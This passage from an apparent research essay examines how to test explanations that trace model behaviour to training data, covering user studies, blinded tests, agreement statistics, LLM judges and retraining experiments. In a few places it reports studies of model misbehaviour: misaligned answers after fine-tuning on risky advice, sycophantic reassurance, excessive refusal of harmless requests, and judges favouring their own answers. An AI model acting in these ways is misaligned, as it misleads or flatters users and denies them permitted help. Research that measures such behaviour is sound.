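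Other attempts to teach people to predict the output of text classifiers have mostly failed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) showed crowdworkers 40 film reviews with explanations of a model's predictions, then asked them to predict its output for 20 more. The explanations did not clearly help. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit the examples and watch the predictions and explanations change. They did only slightly better than guessing, and explanations did not improve their predictions even for simple linear models. These studies did not use training examples as explanations, but a skill spread over billions of words of pretraining data is unlikely to be easier to understand than a linear model.

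*I-CEE* (2023) selects example images to teach people about an image classifier, based on what each person already knows. People who saw its selections understood the classifier better than people who saw those of a rival method. However, data attribution methods select examples for their effect on the model, and those examples may be poor teaching material.

### Examples that make mistakes look reasonable

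When people use a model's output to make a decision, an explanation should help them notice when the output is wrong, but training examples may make errors harder to notice. In two experiments with 349 participants, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that people judged a classifier's mistakes to be more correct when they saw similar cases alongside them. Participants may have learned something true, since a badly written 7 can look very much like the 1s in the training data, but someone who needs to catch the mistake is still worse off.

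Cau and Spano review two earlier studies that fit this result. In one, example-based explanations made people more accurate at predicting incomes when the AI system was right. In the other, on stock trading, people followed a confident but wrong system more often when they were shown examples than when they were shown rules or highlighted features. Examples may simply make people more willing to agree with the system.

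Agreement can also affect how carefully people read. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave participants written reasoning with deliberate flaws. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those with more trust noticed fewer errors. Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice, which is worrying for data evidence because it omits almost the whole corpus.

People's reported trust in a model may not match how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in a language model's answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less when using the interface (a medium-sized effect, Cohen's *d* = 0.44), but their reliance on the model's answers did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

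Even a test of prediction may not show how an explanation works in use. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment with a proxy task, in which people only had to predict the AI system's output. In that task, they trusted the system more when it gave examples than when it gave rules. When people had to make the decision themselves, they trusted it more with rules.

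### Word intrusion

Topic models are an older case in which readability and predictive accuracy diverged. A topic model sorts the words in a large collection of documents into topics, each a list of words with probabilities. For years, researchers judged these models by how well they predicted unseen documents and assumed that the topics would make sense to people.

Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) with a word intrusion task. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but common in another, shuffled the six, and asked people to find the intruder. This is easy when the topic is coherent, as in "violin, cello, flute, harvest, trumpet, oboe", but otherwise people guess and are right about one time in six. The models that predicted unseen documents best did not have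 more coherent topics than the others, and sometimes had less coherent ones.

The same method would work for data evidence. Readers would see five influential passages and one control, and try to find the control. This is better than asking whether the passages look sensible, because there is a correct answer. But the test measures only whether the passages have something in common. BM25 would do very well for a query about films, since five passages about films would make almost any control stand out. ORCA's passages might do badly even though they raised BERT's accuracy.

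### A blinded test of influence

A more direct test would show readers two sets of passages and ask which one shaped the model. Researchers would first have to establish the right answer by retraining, and use only pairs in which the model's behaviour depended on just one of the sets. If they relied on influence scores instead, the test would only measure whether people can recognise the kind of text that scores highly.

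The controls should match the influential passages in topic, length and source. In BERT's film-review task, for example, if an influential passage came from a novel and its hidden word was "bad", its control would also come from a novel and have the same hidden word. The order of the two sets should be random, and the person running the session should not know which is which.

*Bounded logit attention* (2021) reports a comparison of this kind for image explanations. Its 62 volunteers saw a picture of a dog with two regions highlighted. One was the real explanation of the model's decision, and the other was copied from the explanation of a different picture. Volunteers chose the real one 79% of the time and the copied one 6%. But a copied region will often miss the part of the dog that matters to a person, so people could have chosen correctly without knowing anything about the model, which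 topic-matched controls are meant to prevent.

With 100 independent trials, readers who guess will get 59 or more right about 4.4% of the time, and 58 or more about 6.7% of the time. A reader therefore needs at least 59 correct answers for a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The next table shows how likely readers are to reach that score if they can do better than guessing.

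| Readers' true accuracy | Chance of at least 59 correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 4% |
| 55% | 24% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 70% | 99% |

A score below 59 would therefore not prove that readers are guessing. If their true accuracy is 60%, a test needs about 160 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than chance. Even a passing score might not mean much in practice, because a reader with 60% accuracy still picks the wrong set in two cases out of five.

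The trials must also be independent. If ten readers each judge the same ten pairs, they give 100 answers about only ten pairs. Suppose livelier writing leads everyone to the right set in three of the pairs, and everyone guesses on the other seven. The average score is then 65 out of 100. Researchers can use 100 different pairs with a different reader for each, or account for the overlap in their statistics. Hase and Bansal accounted for it by resampling both participants and test items when they calculated their confidence intervals.

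Some readers may also misunderstand the question, since influence on a model is an unfamiliar idea. *CoAX* (2026), which tested whether people could predict an AI system's decisions, excluded 165 of 500 recruits for failing a simple comprehension check. A test of data evidence would need a similar check.

If readers did well, researchers would still need to find out why. A second group could judge the same pairs without being told what behaviour the passages are meant to explain. If this group did equally well, the first group was probably using some general feature of the texts. Researchers could also copy the analysis in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which measured 57 features of an AI system's explanations in a question-answering game. It compared the features that predicted whether the system was right with those that predicted which explanations people chose. Citing evidence ranked high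 on both lists. For pretraining passages, such a comparison might show that readers look for words about films while influence depends on something else.

A reader can choose the right set without understanding what the model learned from it, so a second experiment should test prediction. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) has a suitable design. Its 1,150 participants tried to predict an image classifier's decisions after training with real explanations, uninformative ones or none. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people given uninformative explanations did worse than people given none. With pretraining data, the three groups would read influential passages, matched controls or nothing, and then predict the model's output on new inputs. If the two groups given passages improved equally, readers would have learned no more about the model from the influential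 passages than from the controls.

### How often readers should agree

Researchers often report how often two readers give the same verdict, but this figure is misleading when most verdicts are positive. If two readers each approve 80% of texts at random, without reading them, then on average both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

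κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two readers agree on 75% of the texts, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The weakness is easier to see in the full counts for 200 texts.

| | Second reader approves | Second reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reader approves | 135 | 25 |
| First reader rejects | 25 | 15 |

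The first reader rejects 40 texts, and the second approves 25 of them. So they disagree about most of the texts that either found suspicious, which matter most. If each reader approved only half the texts, the same 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues report only raw agreement between the two people who sorted participants' comments into themes. The two agreed on 80.3% for the interviews and 97.1% for the survey, after workshops where they discussed their sorting. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each theme was, and they don't show how well the two would have agreed without the discussions.

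A high kappa would not prove that the readers are right. Two people who both expect film reviews to explain a sentiment classifier will approve the same passages and may make the same mistake.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read far more passages than a group of volunteers, and it costs much less. Ruis and colleagues used one to search the 500 most influential documents for each question, which few people would do carefully. Language models have agreed fairly well with people on two narrow tasks. In Chang and colleagues (2024), the task was deciding whether a passage states a fact, and for OLMoTrace it was rating a passage's relevance to a response.

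In both tasks, the answer depends only on the text, whereas the text alone does not determine whether a passage influenced another model. A language model that reads data evidence can therefore judge only its plausibility, as a human reader does. Its agreement with human experts shows only that it is a good substitute for their opinion of the text.

Language models also have biases as judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the models could favour an answer because of its position, its length or because they had written it. Asking each question twice, with the order reversed, deals with the position bias. Length bias is harder to deal with, and a larger test would only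 make it look more like skill. If the influential set is longer in 55% of 1,000 pairs, a judge that always picks the longer set will get 550 right. Guessing would rarely do as well, so the judge would appear to recognise influence when it was only comparing lengths.

Some researchers test explanations on models in place of the people who would use them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first, with and without explanations, and uses the improvement to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. It cites *Evaluating Explanations* as evidence that this works. But *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that the automatic test in *Evaluating Explanations* gave significantly different results from the human participants, so the citation gives little support for using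 a model in place of people.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested the idea more broadly by having 14 recent models take part in adapted versions of five published user studies. They did not expect the models to get the same scores as people, only to put the explanations in the same order. This requires less accuracy, because errors that affect every explanation equally cancel out. The order of two explanations is certain to survive if

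|error for the first − error for the second| < |difference between the human averages|

One of the original studies taught people to judge blood alcohol levels. Participants who saw counterfactual explanations scored 63.6% and those who saw causal ones scored 61.4%, a difference of 2.2 points. A model that overestimates the first score by 5 points and the second by 6 still puts them in the right order, but one that overestimates them by 5 and 8 points reverses it. Differences between data attribution methods may well be this small.

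In another of the studies, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 models ranked the explanations in an order that correlated positively with the human ranking, but the 95% interval was entirely above zero for only five. Three of the six possible rankings correlate positively with the human one, so a random guess would succeed half the time. Twelve successes out of 14 would still be unlikely by chance if the models were independent, but several come from the same company and probably make similar mistakes. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such tests alongside user studies, not instead of them. None of the five studies concerned pretraining data.

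Kenny and colleagues also replaced the blood alcohol data with invented data, because the models had probably been trained on text containing the formula. A language model that judges data evidence could have a similar problem if it was trained on the same web pages as the model being studied, or on the paper that reported the influential passages.

### Who has access to the corpus

These tests all require access to the pretraining data. Readers can repeat them for BERT, whose sources are known, or for OLMo, whose developers published the full corpus. The developers of the best-known commercial models generally keep their pretraining data private. If one of them published ten passages as the explanation of a behaviour, outsiders could judge whether the passages looked sensible, but they could not draw matched controls from the same corpus, count near-copies or retrain a model without those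 passages.

Companies have commercial and legal reasons for this secrecy, and some of these also concern the public. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that showing people training examples can expose personal information. An independent examiner with access to the corpus could draw the controls and run the blinded test without publishing the rest of the data, but readers would have to trust the examiner's account of how the passages were chosen.

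## What would make such an explanation trustworthy

An examiner with full access to a corpus would still have to choose tests that fit the explanation's claim. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues separate five questions an explanation might answer. For each question, they list the evidence an answer needs and what that evidence leaves unproved.

| Question | Evidence it needs | What remains unproved |
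|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | That the same data would be useful in later training |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of content, wording and structure, including competing explanations | That the model depends on the pattern people found |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions tested on evidence that nobody used to make them | That predicting scores means predicting the effect of changing the data |
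| Does changing the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures other behaviours | That the reason for the change was right, or that it would work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of how data, internal parts and behaviour are linked | Which data to use in future |

Reading the data evidence answers only the question in the second row. For instance, readers can see that ORCA's entailment examples came mostly from novels, but BERT may not depend on that pattern. Grouping the passages with another model's embeddings would not show whether it does, because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, the model under study may not make the same distinctions.

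A researcher need not answer the five questions in order. A change to the data can work even if the reason for trying it was wrong. The change involving the 32 meaningless sentences of He and colleagues, for example, would have worked even if someone had tried it in the mistaken belief that the sentences taught sentiment.

This position paper reports no new experiments, so the table is a proposal about standards of evidence, meant to help developers choose data for future models. Someone explaining an existing model should probably be stricter about the first row, because attribution scores only estimate what contributed and sometimes disagree badly with the results of retraining.

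### Six requirements and the mistakes they catch

An explanation should say which change to the training data it is about. If *f* is a measure of behaviour, such as accuracy, and θ stands for the trained parameters, Matlin and colleagues distinguish

- removing a text *z*: *f*(θ without *z*) − *f*(θ)
- reweighting it: the rate at which *f* changes as the weight of *z* rises slightly above 1
- replacing one mixture of data, *w*, with another, *w′*: *f*(θ trained on *w′*) − *f*(θ trained on *w*)

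Evidence about the effect of one change to the pretraining data doesn't support a claim about the effect of a different change. Suppose a model scores 80% on some task. It might score 76% if its developers removed all the novels, 80% if they replaced the novels with film subtitles, and 80.5% if they gave the novels slightly more weight. The claim that the model depends on novels is true if they are removed without replacement, but misleading if subtitles can take their place.

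Controls show whether any text would have had the same effect. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, a post about fine-tuning, Rosser and Lee (2026) mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered this to 12.2%, but removing 6,000 random examples lowered it almost as much, to 13.9%. A topic-matched control shows whether any passage on the subject would have had the same effect. A control chosen with BM25 shows whether the attribution method found anything that a word search would have missed.

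The result should also hold under a new random seed, a reworded prompt and another method that estimates the same thing, since otherwise it may be an accident of one run. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same stretch of pretraining from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, and still got different results, which it attributes to noise from spreading the work over many processors. Agreement between rankings is not enough to show that a result is stable. If three texts score 3, 2 and 1 in one run and 1, 0 and −1 in another, the rankings agree perfectly, but the third text has changed from helpful to harmful. A stable result can still be inaccurate, since a biased formula will usually repeat its bias.

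Readers should write down the pattern before they look at new data. Suppose a reader could think of 20 independent patterns, each with a 5% chance of appearing in a list by accident. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, compared with 5% for a single pattern chosen in advance. Matlin and colleagues suggest finding the pattern in one sample of a corpus, perhaps 10 billion tokens, and testing it in a separate, unexamined sample.

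The reader then has to use the pattern to predict something in the new data. A weak test is to predict which new texts will get high scores. This mostly tests whether the reader has understood the scoring formula, and a reader could pass by noticing that the formula gives short texts higher scores. A stronger test is to predict how training on new texts with the pattern will change the model.

Lastly, an intervention should change the target behaviour and little else. If removing data makes a model worse at everything, including entailment, the data may have had no special connection with entailment. Researchers should decide beforehand how much change in other behaviours they will accept, because a good result can make almost any side effect seem tolerable.

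Not every claim needs all six.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Further training on these texts improves the model | Random controls, repeated runs, and test cases that the search did not use |
| These texts helped to produce the behaviour | A stated change to the data, matched controls, repeated runs, and a selective effect when someone changes the original training |
| They did so because of this pattern | Everything in the row above, a pattern fixed in advance, correct predictions on new texts, and an intervention that changes only the pattern |
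| Reading these texts helps people predict the model | A blinded test with human readers and new inputs |

ORCA's result on film reviews comes close to supporting the first claim, but it lacks held-out reviews. Most people who read data evidence will take it as support for the third claim.

### Removing text and training again

Nadkarni and colleagues offer a recipe for changing the original training without repeating all of it. It needs a model with saved checkpoints and a record of the exact data between them, which the OLMo 2 models have. To test what taught a model certain facts, they

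1. choose facts that the model first answers correctly at one checkpoint and still answers correctly at every later checkpoint they test
2. find matching documents in the data just before that checkpoint
3. replace those documents with unrelated ones, restart from the previous checkpoint, and compare the new model with one retrained on the original data.

Their first hypothesis was that a model learns a fact from documents that name both of its entities, such as Paris and France. They tested this on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters by replacing all such documents, which were 0.5% to 4.7% of the data in that stretch. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that named either entity suppressed the learning completely. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

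This is relevant to the study by Sindlinger and colleagues, where it was unclear whether the high scores for single-entity sentences were errors. Documents that mention only one of the entities apparently do help. However, the larger removal replaced between 17% and 44% of the data, and Nadkarni and colleagues warn that big removals also change word frequencies and the mix of subjects. A model whose recent training data never mentions Romania may give "Romania" a low probability as an answer to any question.

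They also moved documents mentioning both entities from the next stretch of training into the current one. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts early.

Exam questions often have no pair of entities to search for, so the documents for these were found with BM25, a word search. On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question cut the smaller model's accuracy on newly learned questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. Replacing documents chosen with embeddings cut it only to 59.4%. Word search can therefore find documents that affect what a model learns, not just passages that look sensible, at least early in training, when these models were learning quickly. An attribution method presented as finding causes should have to beat BM25 in a test like this one.

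Removing examples can also leave a model's behavior unchanged. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples and studied seven of its habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They then retrained it without the 10% or 25% of examples that various attribution methods ranked highest. For most habits, this worked no better than removing random examples, and refusal of harmful requests was the only clear exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less.

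One possible reason is that the attribution scores were poor. Another is that the remaining examples taught the same habit. Rosser and Lee think it more likely that the model already had these habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general way of acting as an assistant that almost any fine-tuning data brings out. When they trained the model on programming problems alone, most of the habits still appeared. If they are right, no small set of fine-tuning examples was responsible, but every method would still have returned a top ten for people to interpret.

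The most striking result in Rosser and Lee's post is disputed. They removed the bold markers from their training examples and found that the model used bold just as often. A commenter reported a quick replication in which removing the markers from the right examples did reduce the model's use of bold, but warned that the replication might contain subtle errors.

Judging examples by reading them worked very well in the financial advice experiment, where the harmful examples were easy to recognise. A language model that did this picked out 97% of the bad ones, and removing the examples it chose eliminated the misaligned answers. But the same kind of judge did no better than chance on most of the seven habits. So plausibility can be a good guide when the cause looks like the effect, but someone has to establish first that it does.

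### Rewriting text, and making a model forget it

Adding weight to a text is easier than removing the text, but it often has only a weak effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares both with keeping an example in place but changing what it teaches.

They worked with fine-tuning data consisting of instruction-response pairs. The behaviour they studied was abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. For each of four models, they used EK-FAC to choose the most helpful and most harmful 2.5% of the examples. They then retrained with those examples removed, doubled in weight, or rewritten so that the responses either declined to answer or gave an answer. They made the same changes to random sets of the same size.

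Removing or doubling the selected examples had small, erratic effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights did not produce a steady relationship. Rewriting the selected examples raised or lowered abstention as intended, and changed it more than rewriting random examples did. Abstention increased most on the two kinds of question used in the search, so the models had not just learned to refuse everything.

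Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives scores on two benchmarks, where higher is better. "Influential" examples are those predicted to help refusal most.

| Change to the examples | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random | WJB-Harmful, influential | WJB-Harmful, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
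| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |
| Doubled in weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Removed | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

The random columns show that almost any examples would have produced a similar fall from 0.792 to 0.334 on that benchmark, so the fall is little evidence for the influence scores, though the scores did help on HarmBench. Rewriting the influential examples to refuse also lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the model refusing harmless requests. But rewriting them to comply lowered the score to the same value, so excessive refusal may not fully explain the drop.

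If rewriting an example's response changes the model's behaviour, that is good evidence that the example is useful to edit, but much weaker evidence that its original text produced the behaviour. The new response has a different gradient from the old one, and Luo and colleagues say that the experiment does not test the influence score's prediction. Influential examples from both ends of the ranking tended to concern unanswerable questions, which may be useful for teaching abstention whether or not the original responses taught it.

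Pretraining text has no separate response to replace, but researchers can still edit it, for instance by swapping one name for another or reordering sentences. Unlike removing the text, such an edit can alter the supposed pattern while keeping the text's length, subject and vocabulary.

Unlearning takes less compute than any form of pretraining, and in OLMo3 it showed that some highly ranked documents mattered more than others on the same topic. But a model that stops giving an answer may still retain something it learned from the text. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of factual knowledge that returns when someone rephrases the question or trains the model further on harmless data. Matlin and colleagues therefore accept unlearning only as a way to screen candidates before testing them by retraining.

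### Linking the data to a part of the model

Removal and rewriting both treat the model as a black box. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) instead looked for the training text that produces induction heads, components of the model that continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

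Their score has the same form as an ordinary influence function, except that it includes only the parameters of the chosen head and replaces the loss on an output with a measure of how strongly the head promotes the token to be copied. They scored about a million training samples from the period in which the head forms, in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Then they repeated that part of pretraining, either ignoring the gradients of the top-ranked samples (10% of the data at most) or inserting extra copies of them. Ignoring the gradients made the heads form later, and inserting copies made them form earlier. The same changes to random samples had almost no effect.

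Many of the top samples were XML, LaTeX, database entries or repeated nonsense such as "Aczg". Someone told that this text improved in-context learning might not believe it, but the text makes sense as training for attention heads that copy repeated sequences. In-context learning also rose and fell with these heads. A reader who knows the mechanism can know what to look for, which partly resolves the puzzle of the passages that Han and colleagues found. The extra data might still have affected the heads and in-context learning separately, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes are possible.

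They also tested the pattern on new text. A language model described the structures in the top 2,000 samples and wrote programs to generate new text with the same structures. Inserting this text raised the heads' scores by 10% to 16% in all four models, compared with ordinary training. This comes close to meeting the prediction requirement, because the new samples shared the structure of the old ones without being copies.

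But the induction heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without the influential samples, and they still developed when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in a short stretch of training. The XML affected how soon the heads formed but wasn't necessary for them to form, so the counterfactual should specify a time as well as a change to the data.

### Does BERT rely on novels for entailment?

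Han and Tsvetkov conclude that BERT relies on novels, but ORCA may have returned novels only because "yes" and "maybe" are rare in Wikipedia.

The published counts offer one hint against the simplest form of the rival account. About 40% of the hidden words in the default set (812 of 2,000) were not label words. Only about 20 examples in the whole set came from Wikipedia, so at least 97% of the 812 came from novels, even though they included words like "in" that are also common in an encyclopaedia. The hint is worth following up but can't settle the question. Some of the 812 were close relatives of "maybe", such as "perhaps", and because ORCA could select the same example many times, the 812 may represent as few as about 120 different examples.

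A proper test starts with a stated counterfactual. A reasonable one is that BERT would be worse at entailment if it were pretrained on the same amount of text, with Wikipedia articles in place of the novels. Removing the novels and testing with the same prompt cannot separate the two accounts, because BERT would also lose most of its practice with "yes" and "maybe", and accuracy should fall under either account.

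Changing the label words would separate them. "Therefore", "meanwhile" and "however" could stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction, since they fit between two sentences and are common in Wikipedia. With these words, the original BERT would first have to reach an accuracy clearly above the 33% expected from guessing.

| Test | If BERT learned entailment from novels | If the label words explain the result |
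|---|---|---|
| Count how many of all the candidates with "yes", "no" or "maybe" hidden come from novels | Clearly fewer than in ORCA's selection | About the same share |
| Repeat ORCA's search with the new label words | Mostly novels again | Novels fall to about their share of all candidates with the new words |
| Pretrain without novels, test with the old label words | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
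| Pretrain without novels, test with the new label words | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Pretrain with the replies in dialogue shuffled, test with the old label words | Accuracy falls | Accuracy hardly changes |

The last row is a form of rewriting. Shuffling replies between conversations keeps every "yes" in the corpus but separates it from the statement it answers. If BERT learned from dialogue how one statement confirms or contradicts another, shuffling should hurt it nearly as much as removing the novels.

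Both accounts could be partly right. For example, the original BERT might score 44% with either set of label words, while a BERT without novels scores 39% with the old words and 41.5% with the new ones. In that case, about half of the 5-point loss with the old words would be due to the words themselves.

The remaining requirements fill in the design:

- Controls: one model should lose a random part of the corpus as large as the novels. Another should lose only the passages that a word search finds for "yes", "no" and "maybe". A third could have film subtitles in place of novels, which would show whether fiction matters or only conversation. Within the novels, narration can serve as a topic-matched control for dialogue.
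- Stability: the result should hold for several pretraining seeds, several templates and both variants of ORCA.
- A pattern in advance: Han and Tsvetkov searched only 0.5% of the corpus, so a fresh sample is easy to draw. A reader might predict that the selected passages will show one speaker accepting, rejecting or doubting what another has said. People could then check this in a blinded reading with matched controls.
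- Prediction: the search should use one part of the MNLI test data and the evaluation another. The pattern should also predict the result on a second dataset, such as SNLI.
- A selective effect: accuracy should fall on entailment but not on a task like sorting encyclopaedia articles by topic. Film reviews would be a poor choice for this comparison, because Han and Tsvetkov think BERT relies on novels for those too.

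### When a full test is too expensive

Accuracy varies between pretraining runs, and BERT's accuracy on entailment was only about 11 points above guessing. Suppose the standard deviation between pretraining seeds is 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point fall, researchers would need nine or ten runs for each version of the corpus. Testing the full corpus, the corpus without novels and the shuffled corpus would take close to 30 runs, not counting the other controls. Few groups would do this for a claim about BERT, and nobody would do it for the largest current models.

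This objection is right about full pretraining, but a study can do some retraining without doing 30 full runs. Chen and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours for training and evaluation in their whole study by using small models and a short period of training. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained their larger model for only 150 steps at a time. Such tests support a narrower claim, because a small model may learn differently and a short period of training misses whatever the model learned earlier. Scoring the data also takes considerable compute. Chen and colleagues needed 384 GPU-hours to trace one component of a 7-billion-parameter model, without any retraining to check the result.

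Matlin and colleagues recommend testing an explanation in proportion to the stakes and uncertainty of the decision it informs. Someone looking for an idea to investigate can reasonably start from a few untested passages. A developer who plans to delete all fiction from a corpus, or a court deciding whether a book shaped a product, needs much more thorough testing.

For the claim about novels, the check that takes the least computation is to count where the candidates with a hidden "yes", "no" or "maybe" come from, which requires no training. If 99% of them come from novels, the high share of novels among the selected label words is no evidence for Han and Tsvetkov's conclusion, although the conclusion might still be true. If only 80% do, something besides novels' share of the candidates makes the search select them more often, and it would be worth repeating the search with new label words,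 which takes more computation but no pretraining.

Even if novels dominated the second search too, that would support only the claim that ORCA favours novels for entailment with both sets of label words. If someone repeated the test on held-out sentence pairs, the results could also support a claim about further training, as described in the first row of the table on claims. Claiming that BERT relies on novels would require pretraining a model without them.
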